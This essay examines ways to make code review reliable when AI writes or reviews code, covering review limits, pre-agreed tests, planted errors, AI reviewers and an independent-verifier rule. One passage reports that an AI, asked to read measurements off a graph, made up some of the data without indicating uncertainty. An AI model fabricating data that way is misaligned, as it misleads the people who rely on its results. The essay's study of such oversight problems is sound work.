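Limiting the number of changes per reviewer makes review more reliable because it gives each reviewer more time per change. If the company's reviewers had twenty hours instead of ten for the 120 changes, and divided the time equally among them, only 1.0 defects would escape. At a dollar a minute, the extra ten hours would cost $600 and catch 1.7 more defects, at about $360 per defect. The extra time is worth the money if an escaped defect costs $500, but not if it costs $100.

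A review limit leaves half the changes waiting unless the company adds reviewers. Managers who still count merged pull requests will then want exceptions, so the company has to hire reviewers, accept fewer changes or decide which ones can go without review.

Splitting a large change helps only if each part gets its own review time. It can also hide faults in how the parts work together. For example, one change might add an annual plan while another rewrites the cancellation code, and each could look right to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other. Newman and colleagues report that one interviewee's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging them would do. Authors should therefore split a change where each part makes sense alone, even if some parts stay large.

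### Sending changes to people who know the code

Reviewers can catch more errors in the same amount of time if each change goes to someone who knows that part of the code. Suppose the billing specialist can recognise 90% of the errors in refund code and the newcomer 50%. With five minutes per change, the specialist catches 57% of the errors and the newcomer 32%. If the company assigns refund changes to them at random, they catch 44% on average. If the specialist reviews all the refund changes and the newcomer takes on other work of equal length, this rises to 57%.

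The gain nearly disappears if she has too many changes to review. With twice as many refund changes in the same hours, she has two and a half minutes for each and catches 35%, hardly more than the newcomer did with five minutes. The newcomer also won't learn about refunds if he never reviews any, and the company will eventually need someone to replace her.

The percentages in this example are invented, but the experiments with radiologists support the idea that knowledge helps people resist wrong output. The evidence from code review is weaker because most of it is about how useful developers find a reviewer's comments.

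### Judging first

Reviewers may be able to protect their judgement by recording it before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 lay people in Spain, recruited online. Each participant assessed three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system also assessed the cases, getting the first two right and the third wrong.

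On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Most of this advantage disappeared when people had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, which was wrong. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance.

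A second experiment, with 260 lay participants and nine cases, gave a similar result. The AI was wrong about three of the cases. Of the participants who judged first, 31.3% gave the right final answer on all three, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, 17% did, 39% gave the right answer, and 45% chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Contradictory advice seems to have made them doubt what they had read. It's hard to say which option a programmer who can only approve or reject would choose if she had the same doubt.

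Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with better results. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court dates or be rearrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then revised theirs. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who judged the ingredients of a meal before seeing an AI's answer were less likely to follow its mistake. Judging first helps in some tasks, but a person who has reached the right answer may still abandon it.

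Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having a third party decide when the two disagree. The programmer can't judge a change before she sees it, but she can write down how much a customer should get back after six months. If she writes $120 and the function returns $150, she will still have a record of her answer when she starts to doubt it, and a colleague can decide which amount is right. Writing the note takes a minute or two. The company could also use it to tell whether she had deferred to the machine or never known the answer, which it can't tell from an ordinary approval.

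This doesn't help the newcomer, who would write $150.

### Tests and specifications agreed beforehand

The company can make that judgement once for everybody. Before the AI system starts work, someone who knows the terms writes down the correct refunds after zero, three, six, ten and twelve months. These become five tests, and the faulty function fails three of them, so no reviewer has to spot the error. Writing the list might take ten minutes, and a computer can repeat the tests after every later change.

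Tests catch only the errors they cover. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined proposed fixes (patches) written by 39 AI agents for a well-known set of software problems. Of the 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, 18.6% failed a stricter set. People had screened the original tests for fairness, so a company's own tests may well let through more faulty patches.

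Stricter tests can also reject good work. When the researchers rechecked 60 patches that had failed the strict tests, they reclassified eight as correct. In most of those eight cases, the tests required a detail that the problem didn't specify, such as the wording of a message.

It matters when the tests are written, as well as what they check. If the AI system writes the function first and then its own tests, both can misread the refund rule in the same way. A person who reads the function before writing the tests may also adopt its assumption.

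### Planting known errors

To find out whether a remedy works, a company has to measure how well reviewers detect errors before and after adopting it. It can do this by planting errors in the review queue, along with changes it has confirmed are correct, much as manufacturers do in attribute agreement analysis.

Suppose a team's reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. The method can therefore reveal a sharp drop in detection within a month or so, but needs much longer to show a modest improvement. At five minutes each, 30 reviews take two and a half hours, plus the time needed to prepare the errors.

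The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 24 real errors that month, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 40 in total, of which they missed about 16.

That condition is the weak point, because errors invented for the test may be easier to spot than real ones. The company could instead reuse old faults that reviewers once missed, but those are probably harder to spot than average, and they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, which would exclude the one in the refund function. Using a mixture is better than using either kind alone, and the company should report the detection rate separately for each.

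Reviewers who know about the planted errors may search harder or object more often. In experiments by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms, so the company needs to count false rejections too. If the company planted errors permanently, the extra alertness might become a benefit. Using the scores to punish individuals would be unwise, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The system must also block planted errors from being merged, even if a reviewer approves them.

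### An AI reviewer as a gate

Many companies now have an AI system review each code change before or instead of a person. Shen and colleagues measured how well this works on errors that tests had missed. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, at three settings that control how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

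| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. They were far from reliable at screening patches, although every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests, which had removed the easy errors.

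The figures may make the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so a reviewer who accepted one of them arguably made no mistake. Without those patches, the researchers could no longer show that more effort helped. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every code submission. The study had no human reviewers for comparison.

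The strongest argument for an AI reviewer is its price. The Opus reviews averaged about nine cents each, while five minutes of the programmer's time costs $5 at the rate used above. At that price, even a mediocre AI review can be worthwhile if the person who checks the work next stays alert.

Suppose an AI reviewer with these rates checks 1,000 billing changes, 100 of them defective, before the programmer does. It removes 41 defects, misses 59 and sends back 81 good changes. If she catches 60% of the remaining defects, 24 escape, compared with 40 when she reviews alone. If her misses and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5, the correlated-miss formula gives 36. If she catches only 32% of the remaining defects, because she also relaxes or because they are harder to find, 40 escape, as many as when she reviews alone.

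### Do people find more bugs with an AI's help?

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), it caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task, so haste is unlikely to explain the difference. They knew the programming language, but some tasks also required domain knowledge they didn't have. The paper warns that the contractors don't represent the best human reviewers.

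A company that keeps its human reviewers also needs to know what happens when they read the machine's comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, a 2025 conference paper by Tufano and colleagues, reports the most useful recent experiment on this. In the experiment, 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems. They did some of their 72 reviews alone and started the others from a review by ChatGPT.

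The developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had raised. With its help, they found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found didn't increase. They saved no time, and their confidence didn't change.

The researchers also imitated a perfect AI reviewer by writing comments on every planted problem and telling the developers that a machine had produced them. Even then, the developers took as long as when they worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With either kind of automated review, they focused on the lines it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a much wider range of places in the code.

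This experiment is weak evidence about how many serious errors people would catch with today's AI systems. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed. There were also few serious errors to find, since only about 14 of the 48 planted problems were functional faults and the rest were issues such as duplicated code or poor documentation. The researchers also chose programs that required no special domain knowledge.

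The effect on attention is more likely to last, because it appeared even when the comments were perfect. Similarly, British mammogram readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. If the AI reviewer overlooks the refund rule and comments on three variable names, the programmer may spend her five minutes on the names. She could reduce this effect by reading the code before the comments, but the experiment didn't test that order.

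*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People can still be more accurate with AI help than without it, even if they are less accurate than the AI alone.

Poor comments also take time to read. In Zhong and colleagues' *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% of respondents found AI comments too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 35% found them inaccurate that often.

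### When the AI reviewer has the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer can miss the same errors as the AI author because neither has the information needed to recognise them. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a refund function's code what refunds the company promised its customers, so using a different model won't help unless someone gives it the refund terms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments on AI code review, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that depended on the rules of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. One function used the wrong interpolation method to calculate an interest rate or similar rate. In all five reviews of it, the AI objected to an assumption about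 sorting instead and declared the implementation correct.

The last experiment used four models from three model families, and detection again ranged from 0% to 100%. The results show that a reviewer from another family can fail on the same sort of bug, but five functions are far too few to show how often this happens.

Changing the reviewing model should help more when the author and reviewer share a habit. If both are the same model, both may accept a prorated refund, while a model with different training might at least flag it. To test this, researchers would have to collect errors from two models and have each model review both sets. Shen and colleagues' results can't settle this because the patches they studied came from many different agents.

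An AI reviewer can also repeat the author's mistake if it reads the author's explanation. If the description of the change says that customers get back the unused part of the year, the reviewer may check the code against that sentence and find that it matches. Shen and colleagues withheld the authors' messages from their AI reviewers. A company could do the same, and should give the reviewer the original terms instead.

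### A rule that the author can't be the verifier

The American nuclear industry's quality standard, NQA-1, requires someone other than the originator to verify safety-related software. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at Idaho National Laboratory applied this requirement to code written with AI. Their program, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. Fusion software doesn't have to meet the standard, but the laboratory develops TMAP8 to comply with it.

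Under the team's rules, the person who directs the AI is the author, however little of the code he typed, so a second person has to verify it. An AI system can't be the verifier, even if the author has asked it to attack the code. The author must also record how he used AI and keep a log of the session, and the code has to pass the full set of automated tests.

By this standard, many AI-authored changes on GitHub have had no verification at all, since only the developer who requested them looked at them.

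The team tried out the rules on two simulations of published experiments. For the first, the AI worked from a paper that was ambiguous about part of its model, and it left out a term for how heating heals damage in the material. As a result, the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing uncovered the omission, which automated checks alone had missed. A second AI reading the same paper might well have left out the same term.

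For the second simulation, the AI had to read measurements off a graph. It made up some of the data without indicating any uncertainty, so a person had to do the work by hand.

Bhave and colleagues make a good case for human review, but a weaker one for requiring a second person to check the work. They don't say whether the author or the independent verifier found the missing term. Their account comes from the team that wrote the rules and has no comparison group. Simulations of past experiments are also unusually easy to check, because the right answer is already published.

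The extra work of a second review is also hard to judge. The team estimates that one such simulation took about six hours with AI, compared with four or five days for a similar one without it. A company that saves that much time on writing has time for a second reader, provided that it doesn't use all the saved time to produce more code. The rule ensures that someone other than the author checks the work, but it doesn't stop the verifier from seeing the author's conclusions first or set a minimum detection rate.

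### What reviewers themselves recommend

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies, apart from AI review, had been most helpful. About 640 people answered, and each could choose two.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more information about the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
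| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

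These are opinions, and the researchers caution that finding a remedy helpful doesn't show that it works. Some votes seem to reflect hope more than experience, because nearly all respondents chose favourites even though 13% had used none of the remedies. Reviewers also see how much work a remedy saves them but seldom how many errors it catches.

Reviewers most favour self-review by the author, which is unsurprising because it shifts work from them to the author. It should remove careless errors with little effort. It won't remove the refund fault if the author believes the wrong rule is correct, and reviewers may look less closely if they know the author has already checked the work.

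Reviewers are more likely to catch that fault if the author states what the code is meant to do. If the author writes "refunds customers in proportion to the months they haven't used", the specialist can object before she has read any code. Writing down what only a few people know also helps, because it gives the newcomer and the AI reviewer a rule to check against. One interviewee warned that AI agents can take such notes too literally and enforce decisions that nobody meant to be strict.

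Asked separately how they divide their attention, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they look at within a change, 36% matched their attention to the risk, and 30% had narrowed the range of code they review. The researchers ranked these habits and spending more time on review by perceived helpfulness, but the differences were too small to say which was best.

Respondents also offered remedies for many faults in AI reviewers, such as running several passes over the same change or adding the team's own rules to the instructions, but they offered none for their own tendency to rely on the AI too much.
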